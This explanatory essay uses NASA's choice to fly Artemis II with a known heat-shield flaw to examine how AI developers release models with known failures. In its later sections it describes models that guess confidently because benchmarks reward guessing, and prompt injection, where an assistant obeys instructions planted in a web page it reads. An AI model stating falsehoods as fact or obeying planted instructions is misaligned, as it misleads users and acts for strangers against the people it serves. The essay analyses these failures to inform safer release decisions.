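# The Artemis II heat-shield decision as a precedent for releasing AI systems with known failures

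## The heat-shield decision and the question it raises for AI

Artemis II was the first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. Four astronauts left Earth on 1 April 2026 in Orion, NASA's capsule for deep-space missions, and landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April. NASA already knew that the design of the capsule's heat shield was faulty, because a shield of the same design had lost chunks of its outer layer on the design's only earlier flight, which carried no crew. NASA kept the shield, brought the capsule home on a different path, and relied on ground tests and models to show that the crew would be safe.

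Companies that build AI systems face a similar choice. A large AI model usually has failures that its developer documented before release. It may, for instance, state falsehoods with confidence or obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Often the developer cannot completely fix or fully explain such a failure, but it can restrict how people use the system, estimate how much harm the failure could do, and release the system anyway. Whether NASA's reasoning supports such a release depends on what that reasoning was and how much of it applies to software.

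### From Artemis I to Artemis II

NASA launched Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight, on 16 November 2022. A primary goal, according to NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion’s Heat Shield Ready*, was to certify the heat shield for flights with astronauts. After the capsule returned on 11 December, engineers found *char loss*, meaning that charred material had broken off the shield, in more than 100 places where it should have worn away gradually. The cabin nevertheless stayed at a comfortable temperature throughout, and NASA maintained that a crew would have been safe.

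By then a similar shield was already on the capsule for Artemis II. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), from the agency's internal watchdog, NASA OIG, records that in May 2024 engineers were still considering both a modified shield and an altered return path. That spring NASA had appointed an independent review team, which spent three months on the investigation and agreed with the engineers that the cause was gas building up inside the shield because too little of it could escape. On 5 December 2024 NASA (2024) announced that Artemis II would fly with its existing shield but follow a changed return path.

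Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, still did not accept this the day before the landing, when Krishna (2026) explained the dispute to general readers in *Artemis II's last test*. The capsule came back in much better condition than its predecessor. The spaceflight writer Marín (2026) reports in *Artemisa II* that NASA published a count in October of 9 places with lost material, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

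### Heat shields, skip entry and arc jets

A capsule returning from the Moon meets the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 miles per hour and must slow to about 325 before its parachutes open. It compresses the air in front of it, which can reach 6,000 kelvin or more. Orion's heat shield covers the blunt end of the capsule, which faces this hot gas. The shield is 16.5 feet across and consists of 186 blocks of a material called Avcoat, each between one and three inches thick. Its front reaches about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit while its back stays near 200. Most systems on the spacecraft have a backup, but the heat shield does not.

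Avcoat is an ablator, a material that protects the capsule by gradually breaking down and wearing away. It is an epoxy resin mixed with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. As the resin heats up, it decomposes into gas and a charred outer crust. The gas carries away much of the heat as it escapes, similar to how evaporating sweat cools skin (the comparison is Marín's), and the crust carries away more as it wears off. This works only if the gas can get out through the crust. The Avcoat on Artemis I had too little *permeability*, which is how easily gas can pass through a material.

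A capsule's path through the atmosphere determines how fast its heat shield heats up and for how long. Apollo capsules came straight in. Orion on Artemis I made a *skip entry*, in which it dipped into the upper atmosphere, used the lift from its shape to rise out again, and then made its final descent. The skip gave it a longer range. An Apollo capsule could travel at most 1,725 miles beyond the point where it met the atmosphere, so the Navy had to keep ships in several remote parts of the ocean. Orion can cover 5,524 miles, enough to reach the same spot off San Diego whenever it leaves the Moon. Before the flight, NASA wrote in *Orion Spacecraft to Test New Entry Technique on Artemis I Mission* that splitting the heating into two milder episodes would also make the ride safer. The milder heating turned out to be part of the problem. For Artemis II, NASA chose a *lofted entry*, in which the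 capsule still rises between two periods of heating, but the rise is shorter and shallower.

Engineers cannot test any of this at full scale on the ground. They use an *arc jet*, a machine that heats gas with a continuous electric arc and blows it through a nozzle, at several times the speed of sound, over a sample of shield material. An exposure lasts from a few seconds to half an hour. The test conditions match flight well but not completely. NASA's *Thermophysics Facilities* says it is practically impossible for any ground facility to reproduce all the conditions of flight at once. *Thermal Protection System Testing and Evaluation at NASA Ames Arc-Jet Complex* (Morgan and Skokova, 2025) says a test can usually match the heating, temperature and pressure, but often cannot match the energy content of the gas or the thickness of the layer that flows along the surface. The samples are also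 small; the largest panels the paper lists are 19 inches on a side, about a tenth of the width of Orion's shield. NASA ran more than 1,000 arc-jet tests before Artemis I and was still surprised by the char loss.

### Margin, tested and modelled

A *known failure* is a fault that somebody has observed and described, whether or not anyone has found its cause or repaired it. Whether a system with a known failure is dangerous to use depends on its *margin*, the distance between the conditions it is expected to meet and those at which it would fail dangerously. The Artemis I shield failed, in that it did not behave as its designers intended, but it did not fail dangerously. The heat never reached the cabin, so some margin was left.

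Engineers can measure a system's margin directly by testing the whole system in the conditions of use, which gives a *tested margin*. Or they can test parts of it, build a model of how the whole behaves, and calculate the margin, which gives a *modelled margin*.

Drivers often rely on modelled margins. Suppose a car has 10 litres of fuel left, has averaged 15 kilometres per litre over the past month, and is 100 kilometres from the next filling station. It should be able to travel 150 kilometres, which leaves a margin of 50. That margin is untested, because the driver calculated it by multiplying a measurement by an average from other roads. If the road ahead climbs a mountain pass into a headwind and the car manages only 10 kilometres per litre, the margin is zero, and the driver could not have foreseen this from the fuel gauge. A worried driver can take a flatter road. Reaching the station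 shows only that the margin was not negative, unless somebody checks how much fuel is left.

NASA's position before Artemis II was close to this driver's. It had tested the whole shield in real use only once, on Artemis I, and that flight took the old path. For the new path, its evidence came from samples, arc jets, wind tunnels and models. Ed Pope, a critic of the decision, complained to Scientific American that NASA had neither changed the material nor flown it again without a crew. He still thought the mission would probably end well, which is consistent with objecting to the evidence.

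A modelled margin can cover conditions that nobody has tested, but every gap in the data behind the model carries over into the margin. Morgan and Skokova, who work with these tests, tell their students that "there is no substitute for flight", and they give an example of a model going wrong. For the mission that took the Curiosity rover to Mars, engineers had picked a shield material and had a detailed model of how it would respond to heat. Then an arc-jet test with gas shearing across the surface set off a runaway failure that the model hadn't allowed for, and the project switched to another material. A partial test exposed the error in that case, but the Artemis I shield had also been through partial tests, and its problem was exposed only when it flew.

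A *flight rationale* is NASA's documented argument that a mission is safe enough to fly. It must show, using the cause of a problem, the tests, the models and any changes NASA has made, that the remaining risk is acceptable. NASA's account of the investigation reports that its teams unanimously agreed they could develop an acceptable flight rationale for the existing shield if the entry changed. "Safe enough" is the right phrase for the standard. Paul Hill, who led the independent review, told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that anybody who calls such a flight safe does not understand the risks. NASA weighs each danger and decides how much it needs to do about it.

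### How an AI developer decides on a release

*Release* means making an AI system available for real use, inside or outside the company that built it. Use inside the company counts because a model that writes the company's software can do damage before any customer uses the model.

Before a release, the developer runs *evaluations*, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Some are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. In others, people or AI models act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then adds safeguards: further training so that the model refuses certain requests, filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, monitoring of use, and limits on who has access. It usually publishes a *system card*, which reports the tests and their results and often lists remaining failures. Outside evaluators may get access before the release. The developer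 decides whether to release the model, typically measures the results against a safety policy it wrote itself, and usually doesn't need a regulator's permission.

Much of this has a counterpart at NASA, but the match is inexact. A system card is mainly a record of tests, while a flight rationale is an argument that the tests are enough, and a developer can publish a very long card without making that argument. An arc jet heats a small piece of the shield in roughly the conditions of reentry, whereas an AI developer can run the entire model as often as it likes, at little cost. But the developer cannot reproduce the conditions of use, which include millions of people with their own purposes, the other software they connect to the model, and attackers who have months to find a way in. So even though an evaluation tests the whole system, a good score gives only a modelled margin for use in the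 outside world.

### When one decision is a precedent for another

A precedent is an earlier decision that gives a reason to decide a later case the same way. Similarity between the two cases is not enough. Courts separate the facts a ruling rested on from those that were merely present, and a lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent looks for a fact the ruling rested on that is missing from the new case. Anyone who cites Artemis II as a precedent for releasing an AI system likewise has to claim that certain features justified NASA's decision, that the AI release shares those features, and that it has no other feature that undoes the justification.

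An argument from this precedent can fail in three ways. NASA's decision may not have been justified, and the crew's return does not show that it was, just as a drunk driver's safe arrival does not justify the drive. The features that justified the decision may be absent from the AI case. Or the AI case may raise problems that Orion's did not. Orion made a single reentry, while a popular model answers so many requests that even a very rare failure will happen to somebody. Some people also deliberately look for ways to make a model fail, and nobody was doing that to the heat shield during reentry. Finally, few users of an AI system have read its system card, whereas the Artemis II crew knew what they were accepting. Their commander, Reid Wiseman, said when NASA announced its decision that the four of them had followed every aspect of it.

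Some precedents in spaceflight are weaker than they first appear. Stahl defends flying people on tested but unproven spacecraft by pointing out that astronauts rode the third Saturn V rocket although the second, which flew without a crew, had engine trouble. That case resembles Artemis II, except that engineers redesigned the fuel lines that broke on the second rocket before anyone boarded the third, while the Artemis II shield flew unchanged. NASA did not treat Artemis II as a precedent for its own later missions. It justified leaving the shield material alone on the grounds that the capsule could avoid the harmful path, the skip entry. Capsules returning from a lunar landing will come in at speeds that require the skip entry, so that justification does not cover them, even though the spacecraft, the agency and the known failure are the same. For those flights, NASA is changing how it makes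 the shield so that the Avcoat is consistently permeable.

Writers on AI risk already borrow from spaceflight, but the case they usually cite is the Challenger accident of 1986, in which seven astronauts died after managers had grown used to a known fault in the booster seals. Challenger serves as a warning. Artemis II could serve as a licence, and an attractive one to a company with a product to launch, because here an organisation went ahead with a known failure and everyone came home. No serious author seems to have made that argument prominently so far. It deserves a careful hearing all the same, and a fair one has to follow the steps that NASA took and ask at each of them what an AI developer would need to have in hand:

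1. Explain the failure. NASA traced the char loss to trapped gas and reproduced the cracking in an arc jet. A developer would need to know why its model fails well enough to predict when it will.
2. Choose a remedy. NASA left the shield alone and changed the path. The equivalent for AI is a set of *operating limits*, restrictions on where, how or by whom a system is used, and they help only if the developer can enforce them.
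3. Calculate the margin. This includes working out what happens if the failure is worse than expected. For AI the calculation often turns on how frequently a failure will occur across a great many uses.
4. Review the decision and accept the risk. Somebody outside the project has to see the evidence, and somebody has to have the authority to say no.
5. Inspect afterwards. NASA got its shield back and could count the damage. An AI developer may have nothing to count, since a person who receives a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

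## Explaining why the Artemis I heat shield lost material

After two years of work, NASA attributed the char loss on Artemis I to both the material and the skip entry, which heated the shield too gently for part of the way down. Because NASA changed only the entry path for Artemis II, its decision depended on the skip entry having contributed to the loss. The evidence that it did is good but weaker than the evidence that the material did, and a figure that one critic took from NASA's files fits poorly with the skip entry being a cause.

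### How gas broke the shield from within

The resin in Avcoat breaks down below the surface of the shield, a process called pyrolysis in *Thermochemical Ablation Analysis of the Orion Heatshield*, a NASA technical paper. Halfway through a reentry, the shield has char on the outside, then a layer in which the resin is still breaking down, then intact Avcoat.

On Artemis I, nearly all the intact Avcoat was close to gas-tight, while the char was permeable. Gas could therefore escape only while the heat kept turning more Avcoat into char. According to NASA's explanation, strong heating during the capsule's first dip into the atmosphere formed char quickly, and the gas escaped through it.

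Then the capsule rose again and the heating eased. The outside of the shield cooled and the char almost stopped growing, but the layers underneath were still very hot and kept making gas. An engineer familiar with the investigation says in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* that the char was the only part of the shield that allowed it to "breathe", so once the char stopped growing, gas from deeper down had no way out.

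The pressure opened cracks parallel to the outer surface, and some reached the joints between blocks, according to AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update*, which reports on NASA's briefing. A crack straight down from the surface would have let the gas escape, but a parallel crack leaves a slab of material with gas pushing on it from below. The engineer said that when the capsule came down for the second time and the shield heated up again, the pockets of gas were already there and the char began to break off.

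Less heat did more damage because the pressure in the shield depends on how fast gas forms compared with how fast it can escape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong heating produces 100 units of gas a second and the fresh char can pass 120, so no pressure builds up. Now suppose the heating eases and production falls to 40 units a second. If the material can pass only 10, the other 30 stay in the shield each second and pressure builds.

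### From honeycomb to blocks

The Apollo capsules used Avcoat without this trouble. So did Orion on a short test flight in December 2014, when it came back at 9 kilometres per second, about four-fifths of the speed of a return from the Moon. Those shields had a different structure from the one on Artemis I. *AVCOAT Density Characterization for Orion Multi-Purpose Crew Vehicle* describes the 2014 version as a honeycomb of fibreglass and phenolic resin with the ablative material filling its cells. Workers filled more than 360,000 such cells by hand for an Apollo shield, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*.

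NASA gave up the honeycomb because it added weight, the handwork was slow and expensive, and a worker who filled a cell incompletely left a void in the shield. Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, switched to blocks that it machines to shape in advance and bonds to the capsule. The company says this takes a quarter of the time that filling 300,000 cells took, according to the space journalist Leonard David.

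But the cell walls had also stopped cracks from spreading. Dividing Orion's shield into 300,000 cells makes each about a third of an inch across, while dividing it into 186 blocks makes each about a foot across. Without the cell walls, a crack could spread across a whole block.

NASA had also changed the Apollo recipe for Avcoat, making "a few key modifications" according to *Post-Flight Assessment of Avcoat Thermal Protection System for the Exploration Flight Test-1*, a paper on the 2014 flight. When the agency announced its findings, Amit Kshatriya, who ran NASA's Moon to Mars programme, listed the changed formulation among the reasons for the failure, along with the shape of the blocks and a gradual loss of knowledge about how to make the material. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) quotes his summary that there were many small links in the "error chain".

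The engineers of the 1960s apparently understood more of this than their successors did. They knew that Avcoat had to be permeable and designed for it. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, written after a January 2026 meeting at NASA headquarters, the former astronaut Camarda (2026) says that the Apollo engineers also expected solid blocks of Avcoat to crack and chose the honeycomb for that reason. He adds that after the 2014 flight, NASA engineers filed a formal dissent against the change to blocks and the programme's leaders dismissed it. However clear the warning was, Avcoat had earned its good flight record in the honeycomb design, and no capsule had returned behind Avcoat blocks before Artemis I.

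### Why the ground tests gave false confidence

The blocks had a long record in the arc jet. While the capsule was still on its way home, NASA reported that this record gave Jeremy Vander Kam, who worked on the shield at its Ames Research Center in California, some of his confidence. NASA had also made a particular effort to imitate the skip entry, but its engineers ran those tests at much higher heating rates than the capsule later experienced. At the higher rates, permeable char formed as expected and let the gas out.

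The heat shield was damaged by a period of mild heating that followed severe heating, a condition the tests had skipped. The tests used high heating rates, and testing something harder than you intend to use it is normally cautious. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one, because more weight always means more strain. But more heat did not always mean more damage to the shield, so passing the tests did not show that it would survive milder heating. More tests at the same high rates would have increased confidence in the shield without making it safer.

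NASA may not have been able to do much better with the equipment it had. It says recent improvements to the arc jet allowed it to match the heating measured on Artemis I.

Camarda disputes that the tests gave no warning. In a report that NASA let him read for one day before the January meeting, he found a figure from a 2019 arc-jet test at Ames in which Avcoat had cracked and shed material. When he asked for the figure at the meeting, he writes, somebody replied that the damage had been easy to overlook, and Kshatriya added, "Hindsight is 20/20." This is only one side's account, but in it neither speaker denies that the Avcoat cracked.

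If the account is accurate, NASA made mistakes in interpreting its tests as well as in designing them. The temperature of the 2019 test would also matter, but Camarda does not give it. If the heating eased off partway through, as in flight, the test was an early instance of the failure that NASA later explained. If the heating was as strong as in the other tests, gentle heating cannot be the only thing that cracks Avcoat.

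### How the investigation found the cause

In May 2024, almost a year and a half after the landing, NASA still had not determined why the heat shield lost material. NASA OIG reported that month that investigators had made Avcoat lose char on the ground, but had not exactly reproduced its behavior in flight or the flight conditions. Senior officials acknowledged that they might never find a definitive cause. The report also contained the only photographs of the damage that NASA had made public.

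NASA OIG considered the char loss a significant risk to future crews because of the debris as well as the heat that could reach the cabin. The lost pieces trailed behind the capsule. Inspectors found no sign that any had struck the crew module, but there were enough of them, and they were large enough, to have caused structural damage that could make a parachute fail. NASA was right that the cabin temperature would have been safe for astronauts aboard Artemis I, but that did not rule out danger from the debris. NASA OIG recommended that the agency make sure it had a good understanding of the root cause before launching Artemis II, and NASA agreed.

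The investigators could examine the failed heat shield itself, which people who study failures often can't do. The shield had also carried pressure sensors, strain gauges, and thermometers at different depths in the Avcoat. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama cut about 200 samples out of it. Others looked inside the material without cutting it. *Tomography Analysis of Orion Artemis 1 Heatshield Sample* describes how a team in Berkeley, California, used X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture of one sample's fine structure.

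The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) brought in specialists from inside and outside the agency. NASA's *NESC Assists in Heatshield Investigation* outlines the center's work, which included contributing to a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, so that investigators can test each one and rule out the wrong ones. The method guards against settling on the first plausible explanation, but it can't help with a cause that nobody thought to include.

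After the flight, NASA ran 121 heating tests in eight series. One facility at Ames heated samples with flowing gas, and another heated full-size blocks with both flowing gas and radiant heat. At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, engineers used only radiant heat and X-rayed the inside of the Avcoat as it heated up. Engineers also tested shapes with missing pieces in two wind tunnels to check their models of how gas flows over a damaged shield. Three laboratories measured the Avcoat's permeability.

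The decisive test used flight data to recreate Artemis I's heating in the arc jet, including the lull between the two dips, and this time the Avcoat cracked. SpaceNews reported that by October 2024 NASA had determined the cause but would not give details until it had finished more tests.

### Why the undamaged patches matter

The best evidence came from the small percentage of the Avcoat on Artemis I that happened to be more permeable than the rest. The investigators found no cracks or char loss in those patches, a finding Kshatriya called "the key clue".

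The comparison between the permeable patches and the rest of the heat shield is unusually good evidence because it was close to a controlled experiment. Both went through the same reentry on the same capsule, so most of the things that can differ between two flights, such as the speed, the path or the weather before launch, were the same for both.

NASA had also identified the patches before the flight, so the team could not have picked them to suit the theory. If investigators had instead started from the undamaged areas and looked for something that set them apart, they would probably have found it, since any two pieces of a handmade material differ in some way.

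How much weight this can bear depends on a number that NASA has not given, the share *p* of the shield that was permeable. Imagine that the damage had nothing to do with permeability and that 100 damaged places fell at random. The chance that every one of them would miss the permeable patches is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. If the patches covered 1 per cent of the shield, that chance is 37 per cent, and their survival could easily have been luck. If they covered 5 per cent, it is about 0.6 per cent, and luck is a poor explanation. (Treating the damaged places as points makes luck look a little more likely than it was.)

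The patches might also have differed from their surroundings in other ways, such as density or position on the shield. To address part of this problem, NASA built a test block with permeable Avcoat in the upper half and non-permeable Avcoat in the lower half, and sent the same pulse of heat over both. NASA says the comparison helped confirm the cause. Francesco Panerai, an aerospace engineer at the University of Illinois, told Stahl that NASA's explanation had "smoothed out" his surprise at seeing the shield fail so visibly.

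Together these results are strong evidence that low permeability caused the damage. They provide much less evidence about the skip entry, because the permeable and non-permeable patches both went through it. The argument for blaming the skip entry depends on comparing the tests before the flight, which used strong heating and supposedly caused no trouble, with the later tests, which copied the flight's heating and produced cracks.

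### The dispute about when the pieces came off

Camarda's most awkward objection concerns timing. If gas built up between the capsule's two dips into the atmosphere, most of the material should have come off afterwards, and the engineer who spoke to Spaceflight Now said that the Avcoat came off during the second descent. But Camarda saw a chart of the losses over time, which he says is in the first volume of NESC report TI-23-0189. By his reading, about 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first period of heating, roughly the first 240 seconds, before the lull that is supposed to have caused the damage.

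Camarda concluded that a new reentry path would do little to prevent char loss on Artemis II. He may have misread the documents, because he had one day to read hundreds of pages and was already convinced that the decision was wrong. He cites the report, volume and figure, so anyone with access can easily check his claim. Most people don't have that access because, according to Camarda, NASA has redacted almost all of the three NESC volumes. In its published explanation, NASA says that the instruments gave insight into the timing of the char loss but gives no further detail.

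Paul Hill, who led the independent review, told Stahl that critics were not working with all the information, and that the review's own experts needed weeks to understand the problem even with help from NASA's engineers. This is a fair point, but it does not explain the 40 to 45 per cent, and outsiders lack the information largely because NASA has withheld it.

The chart may be compatible with the official mechanism. The first period of heating faded gradually as the capsule climbed, so charring could have slowed and gas could have started to become trapped before the 240 seconds were over. If the early losses occurred mostly near the end of that period, NASA's explanation needs only a small correction, but if they occurred while the heating was at its strongest, something else was also breaking the shield. Camarda gives only the total for the whole period, which doesn't show when the losses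 occurred.

That other factor could be water. Camarda reports that Avcoat can absorb moisture, for example on a humid launch pad, and that tests had found the resulting cracks deep in intact material at only about 400 degrees Fahrenheit. He thinks such cracks could make pieces break off early. The undamaged patches don't rule this out, because permeable Avcoat would presumably let steam escape as readily as it does gas from the resin.

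Artemis II's heat shield came back with 9 damaged places, compared with 103 on Artemis I. If the path had no effect on the early losses, and the damaged places were divided over time roughly as Camarda describes for the larger pieces, there should have been 40 or more. Camarda also says that the second shield was less permeable than the first. If so, the material does not explain the improvement. His forecast that the new path would do little was wrong. He could still be right about Artemis I, because the new path changed the first period of heating as well as the lull, and NASA could have removed the cause of the early losses without having identified it correctly.

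### What NASA could reproduce and what it could not predict

NASA reproduced the cracking of Avcoat under the heating of Artemis I, but not the damage to a whole curved shield. Camarda argues that flakes from flat samples four to six inches wide are a poor guide to the large pieces the real shield lost. Tests on full-size blocks partly address this objection, but a block in an arc jet has no shield around it and isn't exposed to the vibration and changing air pressure of a flight.

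The investigators therefore inferred what happened during the flight from the instruments, the samples and the arc jet tests. Nobody observed gas collecting under the char at a particular spot before that spot broke. The inference is good because these sources could have conflicted but support the same cause. It is strongest on why the Avcoat cracked and weaker on the order of events, where the only public figure for the losses over time comes from Camarda and doesn't obviously fit the inferred sequence.

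Predicting when a piece of char will break off is harder still, because an engineer needs to know the pressure beneath it, which depends on the permeability. Camarda says that Avcoat's permeability varies by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within a single block, both from place to place and over time as the material heats up. Cracking also changes the permeability, and therefore the pressure, which affects how far the crack grows. NASA's cracking model estimates whether a crack is likely to start, but by Camarda's account it cannot follow the crack's growth to the point where a piece comes off. A retired NASA researcher whom Camarda brought to the January meeting had built a model that included more of the physics, but admitted that it could not predict when a piece would come off either.

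Researchers are still learning how heat-shield materials break down. *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes experiments at Berkeley that X-ray the inside of these materials as this happens. In one silicone-based material, the team saw a network of fine channels open up that could let gas escape quickly. In another, cork particles vaporised and left hollows. The test chamber reaches 900 degrees Celsius and apparently has no fast-moving air. As of October 2026, the researchers had not yet built the results into the simulations that engineers use.

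When NASA announced the cause, it said its engineers could predict how the spacecraft would respond to changes in the material or entry conditions. This claim was reasonable for the direction of the effect, because fewer cracks should form if the gas can escape or has less time to collect. But the evidence did not let the engineers predict how many pieces would still come off, where they would come off, or how deep the holes would be, which determines how much Avcoat is left between the capsule and the hot gas outside.

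## Explaining a known failure in an AI system

NASA could choose a new entry path because it had an explanation for the char loss. A developer that wants to keep an AI model away from a known failure also needs an explanation, but some failures can be explained much better than others.

### Four levels of understanding

Somebody who claims to understand a failure may mean any of four things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

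1. *Description.* People can say what goes wrong and recognise it when it happens.
2. *Reproduction.* They can make it happen on demand.
3. *Explanation.* They have found a cause that they can change, and changing it makes the failure stop or become rarer.
4. *Prediction.* They can say whether the failure will occur, and how badly, in conditions that nobody has tried.

Suppose a car sometimes stalls in the morning. Its owner can describe the problem on the first day. After a few weeks, the owner notices that the car stalls whenever it has been outside on a freezing night, and can now reproduce the problem. A mechanic replaces a sensor and the stalling stops, which explains the problem. The mechanic may still be unable to predict whether the old sensor would also have failed on a warm day high in the mountains.

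NASA could describe the char loss soon after Artemis I landed, but needed almost two years to reproduce and explain it. NASA could predict that a different reentry path would reduce the loss, but not how much material would still come off.

The AI failures discussed here occur in language models, programs that write text piece by piece using patterns from an enormous amount of existing text. A developer can usually reproduce a failure easily, because it can run the same model as often as it likes, but explaining the failure is harder. Engineers don't choose the billions of numbers inside a model one by one. Training sets them, so there is no design drawing that shows what a particular number does. A developer can therefore have thousands of examples of a failure and very little idea what causes it.

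### Why prompt injection has no complete repair

In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions in text that it should only read. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant carries out an instruction written on the page.

The general cause is well known. The developer's rules, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as one long piece of text. Markers separate the parts, and training makes the model more likely to follow the rules than the page, but nothing in its design stops a sentence on the page from influencing what the model does next. Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can largely fix by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. An ordinary language model has no such separate channel.

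The model can't ignore what it reads, either. A user who asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a recipe on a web page wants the page to affect what the assistant does. A shopping list and a malicious order may look much alike and differ in who wrote them and why. To stop every malicious order, a filter would have to identify the source and purpose of the text correctly every time.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that AI companies can block a particular prompt injection technique once somebody discovers it, but that attackers will always find more, so a general safeguard is impossible with today's models. At one point they call the problem unsolvable. The evidence supports their more modest statement, later in the piece, that nobody knows how much of the problem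 comes from the design of language models and how much from training, or whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through one channel could ever be immune.

Some recent models resist these attacks much better. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Google said that attacks hidden in material the model reads had a 0% success rate against Gemini 4 Carbon, which it launched on 28 October. That is a good result, but it covers only the attacks that Google tried. Avcoat blocks also had a long record of success in tests before Artemis I, but those tests left out the condition that mattered. AI systems have the added problem of attackers who can keep changing a failed attack until something works.

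Developers can therefore describe prompt injection and easily reproduce it, but their explanation is incomplete. They know the general cause but cannot remove it without building a different kind of model, which also makes the cause harder to confirm. NASA could check its theory by heating permeable and non-permeable Avcoat side by side. The equivalent test for prompt injection would compare two models that differed only in whether commands and other text arrived separately. Developers can reasonably expect some text to get past any current model that reads what strangers write, but nobody can predict which text.

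### Why models guess with confidence

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as facts, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, which correspond to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text in a huge collection. It is not obvious why this should lead to false statements if everything in the collection is true. Kalai and colleagues answer by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard as judging, because a model that reliably wrote valid statements would give them higher probabilities than false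 ones, and anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. Leaving out some small corrections, they prove that

(share of errors in what the model writes) ≥ 2 × (share of errors when it judges),

where half of the statements in the judging task are valid and half are false. If the facts follow no pattern and the model has never come across them, judging is a coin toss. The model is wrong half the time, and twice one half is one, so nearly everything it writes about such facts will be wrong.

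Birthdays are facts of this sort, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then according to the theory, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species not yet on the list. In the same way, we can use the number of facts that appear once in the text to estimate how many are missing from it.

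A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but it often doesn't, even after further training that is partly meant to reduce hallucination. The second part of the explanation is that developers compare models using tests that usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by saying "I don't know" to the rest and about 64 by guessing. Guessing also adds about 36 false statements. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

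They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and the model that guesses in the example above falls from 64 to 28. With a threshold of 90% the penalty is nine points.

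This explains the incentive to guess convincingly, but it explains what any particular model does less well, because it rests on proofs and a survey of tests. A direct check would be to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

Comparisons between existing models give some indirect evidence. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on factual questions across many topics in a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The October rates below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November rates from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

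| Model | Developer | Month in 2026 | Wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. If, for example, it got 60 questions out of 100 right, 59% of the other 40 would be about 24 wrong answers. Google's newer model, Carbon, got 58% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5 per 100 questions. Its older model, Argon, got 48% right and about 2% wrong. Carbon knew more but also gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

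Artificial Analysis gives Carbon an overall score of 54 on the test and Argon 46. These scores are close to the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which would be Kalai's rule with a threshold of 50%. If Artificial Analysis does score the test this way, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it ranked just above Argon with about eight times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, Argon would score about 29 and Opus 5.5 about −90, although both might guess less if the questions stated the penalty. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the setting where the model is used.

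The low rates also show that a strong model does not have to guess this much. In September, Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index, partly because of its lower hallucination rate, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But unlike two patches of Avcoat on the same shield, models from different companies differ in almost everything, so the comparison cannot show that scoring caused the difference.

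*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two other explanations. The first is a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If hallucination could not be prevented at all, developers could only manage it and warn people about it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. This is compatible with the proof, because such a program would decline most questions. The second explanation is that models are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. To the extent that this causes hallucination, new scoring rules for factual tests would not fix it.

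Failures with different causes can also share a name. DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case something like D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, answered correctly by first spelling the word out, which is a different remedy from admitting ignorance.

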